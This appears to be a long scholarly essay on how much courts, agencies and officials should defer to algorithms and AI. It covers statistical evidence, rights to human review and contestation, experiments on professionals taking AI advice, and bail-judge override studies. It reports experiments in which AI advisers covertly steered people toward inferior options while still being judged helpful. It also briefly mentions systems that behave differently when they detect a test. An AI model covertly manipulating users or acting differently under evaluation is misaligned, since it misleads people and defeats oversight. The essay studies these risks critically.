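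The discomfort remains even if the number of gatecrashers rises to 900. Judith Jarvis Thomson explained it in 1986 by arguing that a court needs evidence with the right causal connection to the defendant's conduct. A witness who saw him climb the fence says so because he climbed it. The figures for the crowd would be practically the same whatever he had done, so a correct verdict based on them would be a matter of luck.

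David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) ask instead what the court would have believed if the defendant had paid. It would probably have believed a decent witness who said so, but if it relied on the crowd figures, it would still have found against him. Philosophers say that a belief lacks *sensitivity* when, as in the second case, it would have been held even if it were false. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, since it would be strange to accept more wrong verdicts just so that the right ones count as knowledge. Their reason for valuing it is practical. If the court will hold a spectator liable because of what the crowd did, paying at the gate barely improves his legal position, so he has little incentive to pay.

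One objection to refusing statistical proof is that it makes courts less accurate. In Cohen's case the difference is small: rejecting every claim gives the wrong result for 501 people, and accepting every claim gives the wrong result for 499. With 900 gatecrashers, the figures are 900 and 100. Courts also accept eyewitnesses, and one who is right 80% of the time is worse evidence than a statistic that is right 90% of the time. But these counts assume that the number of gatecrashers stays the same. If people learn that paying doesn't protect them from liability, the rule that looked more accurate may lead more of them to climb the fence next year.

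No forecast can pass Thomson's test as it stands, because a hearing that a defendant misses next month can't have caused any evidence available today. A judge's own forecast fails for the same reason, so the test gives no reason to prefer it to a system's. The test matters more for findings about the past, such as whether a tax return is fraudulent. A false invoice passes because the fraud produced it, but a score based on trade and postcode fails because an honest taxpayer with the same trade and postcode would get the same score. The incentive argument does apply to forecasts. Counting missed hearings in a bail score gives people a reason to turn up, but counting age does not.

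A tax office could respect all this and still use accurate software to choose which returns to investigate, as long as the office looks for evidence about the particular taxpayer before imposing a penalty. This would reduce the software's authority somewhat while keeping most of its usefulness.

### A human decision or a better one

Many people want a person to make the decision, as well as wanting it to rest on particular evidence. Governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some right to human review of important automated decisions, according to *The right to human decision*. The best argument for this right may be a case like that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one official made the effort to check.

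In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) rejects a general right to have a human decide. He considers state decisions about benefits and coercion, and limits machines to high-volume tasks with enough past data for good predictions, which excludes many trials. Within those limits, he argues, people who want accuracy should usually prefer the machine. American courts interpret the constitutional interest in accuracy as requiring a tolerable error rate across a whole process, not a correct result for each person.

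Huq doesn't think that people are easier to understand than machines. We can't observe how a judge reaches a conclusion, and courts need elaborate rules of evidence to deal with human testimony. Huq notes that most criminal defendants take part in their cases through a lawyer, and he infers that the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified, since a welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a hurried stranger who dislikes her.

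Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", a term he uses to cover due process, privacy and equality as well as statistical calibration. Coglianese (2024) goes further in *A Right to a Better Decision*, saying that if machines do better on every relevant measure, people may one day demand a right to a machine decision. He points out that eBay already settles disputes with an automated tool, and that customers who use it are more likely to come back than customers who never have a dispute.

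On this view, insisting on human decisions can do real damage. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. People then made the decisions, and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. In *Robophobia*, Woods describes a general bias in favour of people over machines that perform better, and argues that this bias will do more harm as machines improve.

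Appeals to human reviewers can also make decisions less accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?* imagines that most students who object to a grade have wealthy parents, and that many of their low grades are correct. Reviewers who give in to them will add errors. The essay therefore recommends reviewing how the whole system performs. That would help someone like Catherine Taylor if the error in her case were part of a pattern, but an unusual error might never show up in the averages. To catch it, someone has to look at her file, even if that reviewer has no general power to substitute his own judgement for the system's.

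*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people shouldn't have to trade away basic rights because a calculation shows that they would be better off. This is a serious objection if those rights protect something other than good outcomes, but if their purpose is to prevent mistakes, a procedure that makes more mistakes serves them poorly.

### Who must give the reasons

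Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies have to defend the reasoning behind their decisions even when they use AI, a duty that a right to a better decision could leave out. When Dutch civil servants reviewed childcare-benefit claims that an algorithm had flagged as possible fraud, they had no information about why it had flagged them, so they couldn't defend the score whatever they concluded.

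The idea that reasons matter as well as results is very old. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato about two doctors. One simply treats the patient, while the other first persuades him to cooperate. Cleinias, a character in the dialogue, finds the second far better. Someone who cares only about accuracy would want to know which doctor cures more patients. But unlike a patient choosing a doctor, a citizen who distrusts her tax office usually can't go to another one.

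One reply to Cofone is that human officials often don't give their real reasons either. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) makes a version of this argument that applies even to honest and capable judges. It is based on *normative uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known. For example, a housing official has one flat and two families. She thinks it somewhat more likely than not that only present need should count, which would give the first family a slightly better claim. But she suspects that years on the waiting list may count too, and if they do, passing over the second family would be a grave injustice. She might reasonably give the second family the flat to avoid the worse mistake. Her letter, however, will probably defend the decision as if she were sure that waiting time counts. Cox concludes that the demand for explanations that match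 the real reasoning gives no reason to prefer human judges.

In the housing case, though, the letter is still useful even if it doesn't faithfully record the official's thoughts. The first family can challenge the reason it gives, a court can test whether the law allows that reason, and the office must explain itself if it ignores waiting time next month. Cofone's demand still holds if the public body must adopt its reasons and answer for them, whoever or whatever first produced them.

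The greater threat to the duty to give reasons may be that reasons are now easy to produce. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications without better decisions, and wants reforms that make agencies accountable for outcomes. An agency could let one system choose and then have another write a persuasive defence. The duty has some force only if agencies sometimes change decisions because they can't defend them.

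### When nobody is sure what "better" means

Cox also uses normative uncertainty to argue against Huq and Coglianese. A right to a better decision assumes that somebody knows what counts as better. Engineers usually handle uncertainty about this by choosing an objective and building it into the machine, which Cox argues is irrational in two ways.

First, it ignores the stakes. A machine that counts only present need will always give the flat to the first family, even if that family is only slightly needier and passing over the second might be a grave injustice. Second, it can violate *dominance*, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option that is no better on any view and worse on some. If the families are equally needy and the second has waited longer, the second has at least as good a claim on both views, but the machine would rank them equally and could choose the first.

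Better engineering could meet part of this objection. A designer could give the machine both views and a weight for each, so that it breaks the tie correctly. The stakes are harder to account for, because there is no agreed way to compare a slight advantage on one moral view with a grave injustice on another. But officials have no agreed way either, and legislatures routinely write objectives into statutes. Cox's argument is also much stronger against recommendations than against predictions. An official can accept a system's estimate of how likely each family is to become homeless and still be just as unsure who should get the flat.

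Huq accepts part of the point, since he would keep machines away from ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements. But setting a threshold or a target can involve such a judgement even when the task looks technical, as with the bail score's 25% threshold. An institution that has good reason to defer about probabilities still needs to keep checking for value judgements that someone has already made on its behalf.

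### Whether accurate AI still damages institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that this debate gives too much attention to single decisions. Members of courts, universities and the press also pass on knowledge, dispute the rules and gradually change them, they say, and the public accepts the results partly because it can see this happening. In their account, AI harms institutions both when it errs, because people have to repair the damage, and when it succeeds, because people become less skilled and less valued. Even a perfectly accurate system could therefore weaken an institution.

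Hartzog and Silbey especially worry that people will lose occasions to disagree. When software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, for example, a patient may learn only that her costs have risen. She can't tell whether there was a good reason, and no employee has applied the rule, found it absurd in her case and complained to a superior. Hartzog and Silbey think institutions adapt through such friction.

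Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, objects that critics who warn that AI weakens institutions are describing institutions as they are supposed to work (reported in Horwitz, 2026, *Robby the Robot vs. the Little Platoons*). In practice, someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Horwitz finds the critics' warning valuable but adds that institutions were losing authority, and their members' commitment, well before AI arrived.

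Parts of Hartzog and Silbey's case are weak. They claim that AI can only look backwards and that predictive AI works only if nothing else changes, which is hard to reconcile with AI forecasters that match the best people on questions about new events. They also claim an "inevitable atrophy" of skill, but the survey they cite is weak evidence for this because workers reported on their own effort and confidence. Their argument about disagreement doesn't depend on either claim, since someone can accept that a system is usually right and still worry that nobody in the institution will object when it is wrong.

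### Power that people cannot contest

The last objection to deference would remain even if the system were always right. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power over you, however well they use it. By the same reasoning, a ministry dominates citizens if it acts on outputs they can't challenge, even when every output is correct. The software has no will, so the power belongs to the officials and companies that control it.

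*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) frames the underlying question as why some people may hold power over others when all are free and equal. Accuracy alone doesn't justify that power. A neighbour who could run your finances better than you do has no right to take them over. Democracies don't restrict the vote to citizens with the best forecasting records, even though a parliament of superforecasters might make fewer mistakes.

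A defender of deference can reply that human officials dominate people too, and that a published rule which treats like cases alike is less arbitrary than a judge's mood. That is often true, and it supports using the system under public control, but it does not support removing the means of challenging it. Non-domination requires that people can bring challenges and that a body with the power to change the result will consider them properly. It does not require officials to overrule the system often. If the system is very accurate, most challenges should fail.

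A person needs more than an explanation to challenge an algorithmic decision. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows what the decision rested on, but without access to the evidence she can't verify the score, test alternatives or rebut it. Kaminski and Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) proposes an individual right to contest, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that even publishing how an algorithm works can leave citizens dependent on experts to interpret it, and favours explanations that help the public scrutinise how officials use their power.

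Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes non-domination to require a practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions. Rost, the only rater, judges American sentencing software deficient by that standard because defendants can't inspect the model or contest its inputs. Since the models are simple statistical ones, he suggests that a court could order disclosure and let a defendant's expert check them. Disclosure would help much less with a system that no official or outside expert can evaluate, or one that behaves differently when it detects a test. A right to contest such a system's outputs would be of little use unless the institution had some independent way to find out when they were wrong.

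## Experiments on people who are given machine advice

A right to contest a system's output does little good if the officials who hear the challenge adopt whatever the system proposed. Office records seldom show how much a system influenced anyone, but experimenters can measure this by randomly assigning people different advice and comparing what they do.

### Advice on choices with no right answer

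*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a trial of this kind from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour working with an AI agent that writes and runs code. They had to estimate how an advisory programme had affected the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

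On the way, they had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- They could measure yield per hectare or yield per dollar of operating costs.
- They could adjust for known differences between farms, or compare how much enrolled and other farms had changed over time.
- They could assess the programme for all the cooperative's members or only for the farms that had enrolled.
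- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

In the experiment described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a competent analyst could defend either option each time. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent was instructed to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly favoured the other side.

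The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% that chance alone would produce. If the agent settled some share of the choices and the analysts made the rest as if it weren't there, half of the rest would match the agent's option by chance. On that assumption, the agent settled about 72% of the choices, and chance matches account for the other 14 points.

When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time. But for 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and for 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the effect may therefore come from people who had no opinion rather than people who changed their minds.

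Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may be right, since someone who accepts a good argument has made a judgement, and people don't usually credit the colleague who persuaded them. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't say how many analysts were persuaded and how many just went along. Either way, a public body could in good faith give reasons for its decision that had been selected by a coin toss.

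These choices resemble policy decisions more than most laboratory tasks do. A ministry that evaluates a farm subsidy also has to decide how much each farm's results count. It can weight farms by production to learn what the subsidy did for the country's output, or count them equally to learn what happened to a typical farmer. No later event will prove either choice wrong, and a reviewer who checks the ministry's work won't find a mistake in either. The odds of 3 to 1 against the tax inspector came from two track records, but nobody can have a track record on questions like this.

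The choices also affected the conclusion. When the agent leaned towards one of the two final recommendations, analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make it, though this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That gap is only about ten of the 50 analysts, and the analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a minister who makes only the final decision, and leaves the technical choices to staff and their agents, may have little control over the outcome.

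A sample of 50 is large enough to show that an effect of 72 points isn't a fluke, but too small to show who resists it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, though a trial this small could easily miss a useful reduction. All the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. A treasury economist who has worked on the same tax for twenty years might be much harder to move. The analysts also did only one task, with made-up data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started.

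Analysts still did better with the agent than without it. IT之家 also reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the agent cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) watched 20 professionals use an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work. The weaker participants may have delegated more, so the study doesn't show that delegation caused the errors.

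In ordinary use, nobody flips a coin to assign the agent a preference. When the researchers ran it without an assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Twenty agencies using the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion in the same way, and an outsider might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers covertly promoted an inferior option. The 233 participants made everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The advisers that did this moved preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points on financial questions and 20 on emotional ones. More than three-quarters of the people who used them still called them helpful,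 so an institution can't rely on satisfied staff to report a problem.

### Whether a human adviser would have done the same

Anthropic's trial had no group of analysts who worked with a human colleague. This is its most important gap, because people who speak first in meetings have always had a lot of influence. If analysts would also have sided with an equally confident colleague in 86% of the choices, the problem is one-sided advice, which institutions have long experience of handling, for instance by asking somebody to argue the other side.

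Some experiments keep the advice the same and change only its supposed source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 people messages about public policies. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people* that the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and that it made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label. On this evidence, arguments don't gain authority by coming from a machine. But a label can't capture every difference between a machine and a human colleague, who gets tired, admits to doubts and doesn't have a fluent answer to every objection.

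With grades, the label did matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and told them that either an AI or another teacher had assigned it. Silicon Canals, which puts the sample at 1,339 serving teachers, describes a harsh version in which the student had four of five parts right but received only five of the eight points, and everything needed to see the mistake was on the screen.

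The teachers could then revise the score, and the researchers measured how far the revised score was from a fair one. When the original score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if the teachers thought an AI had assigned the score, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the original score was too lenient, whether the teachers thought an AI had assigned it made no significant difference.

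The 22% larger gap is relative, so if teachers left an average of one point uncorrected when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, they would leave 1.22 points when they thought an AI had. Teachers therefore deferred somewhat more to the AI, but they did not follow it blindly. The extra deference was for harsh errors, though, which are the ones that hurt the person being assessed. In a benefits office, such errors would take money away from claimants.

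These teachers had all the facts, more than enough skill and the authority to change the mark. They weren't enthusiastic about AI either, as the title of Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, suggests. An agency whose staff survey shows widespread scepticism about AI shouldn't assume that staff will correct the AI's mistakes.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

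Officials can often postpone a decision instead of following or overruling a system. A court can adjourn, and a regulator can refuse to approve a drug until it sees more data. To do this, they must first recognise that they don't know enough.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that hardly anyone writes about online because a language model was likely to invent an answer, and the model they used was almost always wrong.

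In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the next three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The third experiment also asked people how confident they were. The fourth dropped that question and reminded people of the payments every time. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

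| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with AI answered nearly everything and were correct about a third as often as people without it. They must have abandoned some answers they would otherwise have got right. Their confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

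Payment helped somewhat. In the third and fourth experiments, where people had to request the advice, those who stood to gain or lose money asked for it less often. In all three experiments, they were right more often than unpaid people with the same AI. In the last two experiments, payment also made them more willing to decline, but they were still far less willing than people without AI.

A participant in the fifth experiment who saw the AI's advice would have lost about 39 cents on average over the six questions under the payment rule, compared with about 4 cents for one without AI. Answering "I don't know" six times would have cost nothing. These are small sums, but the basic fee for taking part was only 30 pence.

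The result could still reflect sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues say it can't because the AI was nearly always wrong. The participants presumably didn't know how bad it was, and an AI that answers a factual question is usually worth listening to. In the researchers' own check, several leading models often got most of these questions right. Someone used to AI of that quality would be making a reasonable choice by following the advice, even though the AI in the experiment had been set up to be wrong.

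The experiment also doesn't show what happens with an AI that is right 90% of the time. With such a system, answering more questions would usually be an improvement. The worrying cases for an institution are the remaining 10%, especially new kinds of case on which nobody has tested the system. If a fluent answer makes officials stop noticing that they lack the knowledge to decide, they won't ask for the extra evidence that could reveal the error. The film experiments make this plausible, but they don't measure how often it would happen with a good system.

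### Admissions officers and radiologists

Not all professionals follow the machine advice they are shown. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment on real admissions decisions, covering 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle.

To avoid giving some applicants falsely low scores, which would have been unethical, the researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but had learned from slightly different years of past applications. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, by about two points on average, and a random draw decided which one the admissions officers saw. When the scores differed, the officers had in effect a 50% chance of seeing the better one.

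Showing the higher of the two scores seemed to have little effect on admissions. The admission rate rose from about 4.0% to 4.4%, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores did not consistently produce larger effects.

The result is less reassuring than it looks because the confidence interval still allows an increase of about one percentage point. At a university this selective, that would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter, though it would be negligible if half the applicants got in.

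The officers also had few reasons to defer to the score. It predicted whether the university would admit someone, based on the university's own past decisions, so there was little reason to think it was better than the admissions office's judgment. The office presented it as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, without a recommendation or an argument. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the score or used it while allowing for some error. The experiment shows that people can be given a score without letting it decide for them. It is much weaker evidence about how they would respond to an agent that can explain, at length and on request, why an applicant should get in.

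Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists also give machine predictions too little weight. They gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and, separately, contextual information that the AI didn't have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves, an instance of correlation neglect.

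Experience may explain the contrast with Anthropic's analysts. Radiologists and admissions officers have judged thousands of cases and form their own view of each new one, while the analysts were working in an unfamiliar field and often had no view of their own to weigh against the agent's. If so, a machine's influence depends heavily on whether people still practise the task. But the Greek teachers grade work all the time, and they deferred a little more to the AI than to a colleague, so practice can't be the only factor.

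### Whether the pair beats its better half

A person and a machine can fail to do better together than either would alone if the person defers too much or too little. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains.

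The results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task, which matters more for institutions than the average does. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This fits the tax office calculation. The experiments mostly used systems that are now very old, and as AI improves, adding a person makes the results worse on more tasks.

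Newer results haven't overturned this. The rules that Xu, Shi and their colleagues built for choosing between human and AI answers did almost no better than the better of the two alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists stop making their two mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. A hospital can do this if it knows in advance which scans suit the AI. A court would find it harder, because the facts that make a case unusual may emerge only at the hearing.

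People may also step in at the wrong moments. Lee and colleagues cite work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Such monitors could override a system often and still leave its worst errors uncorrected.

Human judgment can still help. The radiologists did improve when they had information that the AI lacked, and the bail judge who hears about the hospital is in the same position. But most experiments give the person and the machine the same material, which leaves the person with little to add. They fairly test an official who rereads the system's inputs, but are a poor test of one who goes out and finds new facts.

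### From one analyst to a committee

Whether a committee is safer than an individual depends on where its members' opinions come from, because a majority vote strengthens any leaning they share. Suppose three members of a regulator's board each analyse a question with the same AI agent and, like Anthropic's analysts, each adopt its preferred option 86% of the time. If they vote without discussion, the agent's option wins about 95% of the time.

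Discussion could change this. In the same example, at least one of the three members prefers the other option in about 36% of cases. Anthropic's agent had influence partly because it argued for only one side, and the analysts often didn't ask for the other. A dissenting member could supply the missing argument, especially if the members had written down their views before consulting the agent. Experiments on people working alone can't show whether the others would listen.

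Courts and parliaments have more protection, at least in principle. A defendant's lawyer has a professional duty to argue against the prosecution, and an opposition party has good reason to attack the government's forecast. An analyst working alone with an agent has no such opponent. The protection weakens if both sides prepare their arguments with the same model, because they may accept the same assumptions without noticing that these could be disputed.

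Experiments with people whose jobs involve such decisions, including the teachers and the admissions officers, have had mixed results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. An employer or a bank might well put such people in charge of catching discrimination, but their review by itself didn't prevent it. In a laboratory study, Green and Chen found that a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. A judge using the score might therefore estimate a defendant's risk more accurately but make a decision further from the one the law intends.

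The stakes also differ outside the laboratory, but it isn't obvious whether this makes people use advice better or worse. A judge has more reason to be careful than someone who might lose 10 cents on a question about a film. But the film experiments paid people for being right, whereas an official may mainly want to avoid blame.

Institutions also cannot count on the public to demand careful human review of an algorithm's recommendations. HKU Law (2026) summarises two experiments in which 7,651 people judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. On average, a cursory review improved perceived fairness as much as a careful one. Among Black liberals, however, human review only reduced the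 difference.

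## Court and child-protection records: what happens when officials overrule a risk score

A bail judge has more practice at her task than most people in these experiments, and more to lose. Her court also records her decisions, but the records are missing much of the evidence needed to tell whether her overrides do any good. A defendant in jail can't miss a hearing, so nobody finds out what he would have done if the judge had released him.

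Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss a hearing or are arrested again, which researchers call *pretrial misconduct*. The court's software would also have released 80 defendants, but the judge released only 70 of those, nine of whom committed misconduct. The judge kept the other ten in jail. If none of the ten would have committed misconduct, the software's misconduct rate would have been 9 in 80, or 11%. If all ten would have, it would have been 19 in 80, or 24%. The judge's rate of 15% is between the two, so the records don't show which chose better.

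Researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which computer scientists call the *selective labels problem*. One quick fix is to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. But the judge may have jailed a man because a police report described threats against a witness, which the software doesn't consider. The quick fix assumes that such information doesn't improve the judge's decisions, which is the question researchers are trying to answer.

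### Comparing each judge with the software

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's software added up points for facts such as earlier arrests and convictions, sorted defendants into six levels of risk, and recommended detaining those in the top level. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

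Judges sat in shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random once the researchers allowed for the time of the shift. On average, then, every judge saw equally risky people. If one judge had released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would have been a fair estimate for all defendants, including those her colleagues jailed. No judge did, but several released more than nine defendants in ten. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released and drew a line through the 62 points. At a release rate of 100%, the line gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%.

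They then did the same using only defendants whose scores fell below a cutoff. This gave the misconduct rate that would have resulted if the software had released everyone below that cutoff. The rate was 13.8% at the city's actual cutoff, which would release about 84% of defendants. They repeated this for other cutoffs to get the software's misconduct rate at any release rate between about 70% and 100%.

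Finally, the researchers compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 90% of defendants, they compared her with software that released the 90% with the lowest risk scores. The result therefore doesn't depend on how harmful one thinks jail is. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the software does but is more lenient will have the same misconduct rate as the software at her release rate, so her overrides won't affect the comparison. She can do better or worse only by ranking people differently. The researchers also corrected for luck, since a judge with few cases can easily look much better or worse than she is.

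Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The other 10% beat the software. Following the software at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year.

In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% figures and describe "most" judges' overrides as no better than random. "Most" is safer than the working paper's 69%, which has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way.

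The line through the 62 points implies that judges jailed the safer defendants, which is odd enough to cast some doubt on the line. Among defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, which is more than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Since 17% of defendants stayed in jail, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed would have misbehaved if released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% changes it by about six. A more flexible curve through the same points gives 13.5% for all defendants, which puts the rate for the jailed below 2%, and that is hard to believe.

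The main finding holds even if the line isn't followed all the way, though. Angelova and colleagues also followed it only as far as the most lenient judge, allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that point, and found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the software. Without the rota, the same method shows only that the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Judges in this city had little chance to learn anything that wasn't on paper. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The data therefore include few cases in which a judge learned something new from a defence lawyer, such as that the client had been in hospital. They mainly show how well judges overrule software after reading a report. Judges might do better when they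 overrule it because of facts they learned in a proper hearing.

New York's judges also ranked defendants' risk poorly, according to an earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review in *Man and Machine*. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

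### The judges who beat the software

Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and the standard error on that share is six percentage points, so the data can't quite rule out that no judge truly beat the software. The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger. Judges whose misconduct rates were one point further above the software's than their colleagues' in the first half of the period were, on average, still about 0.7 points further above it in the second half.

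The estimates for single judges are too noisy to identify the six. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the software with all the rest, a broader group than the 10%. The better group overrode the software about as often as the weaker one. Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that result is only just statistically significant. With eight characteristics tested, at least one would reach significance by chance about a third of the time.

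The two groups differed in how they used facts that the software ignored. The researchers trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions using only the software's inputs. Both models did slightly worse than the software and about as well as each other, so the groups handled those inputs similarly. But the better judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever the weaker judges added to those inputs made their decisions worse.

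The written reports suggest that weaker judges gave some facts the wrong weight. They were more reluctant than better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or about whom a court officer had noted a warning sign, although both facts did predict misconduct. After weaker judges handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely moved. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug problems and money.

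Better prediction may not fully explain the better judges' results. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision gets people to court, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at predicting who would have turned up without it. Choosing effective conditions would still be a good reason to have a judge, but it would be a different skill from knowing when the software is wrong.

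A court can't simply let its best judges override the risk score and require the others to follow it. The average judge in the study had about 600 cases, which wasn't enough to identify the best judges reliably.

### When a recommendation gives cover

The mid-Atlantic judges saw a score and a recommendation together, so it's hard to know which influenced them. Kentucky introduced the two at different times. It has scored defendants since 1976, and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version in force from March 2011, which had twelve questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a previous conviction for a violent crime added one. Judges saw only whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law left the scoring unchanged but recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

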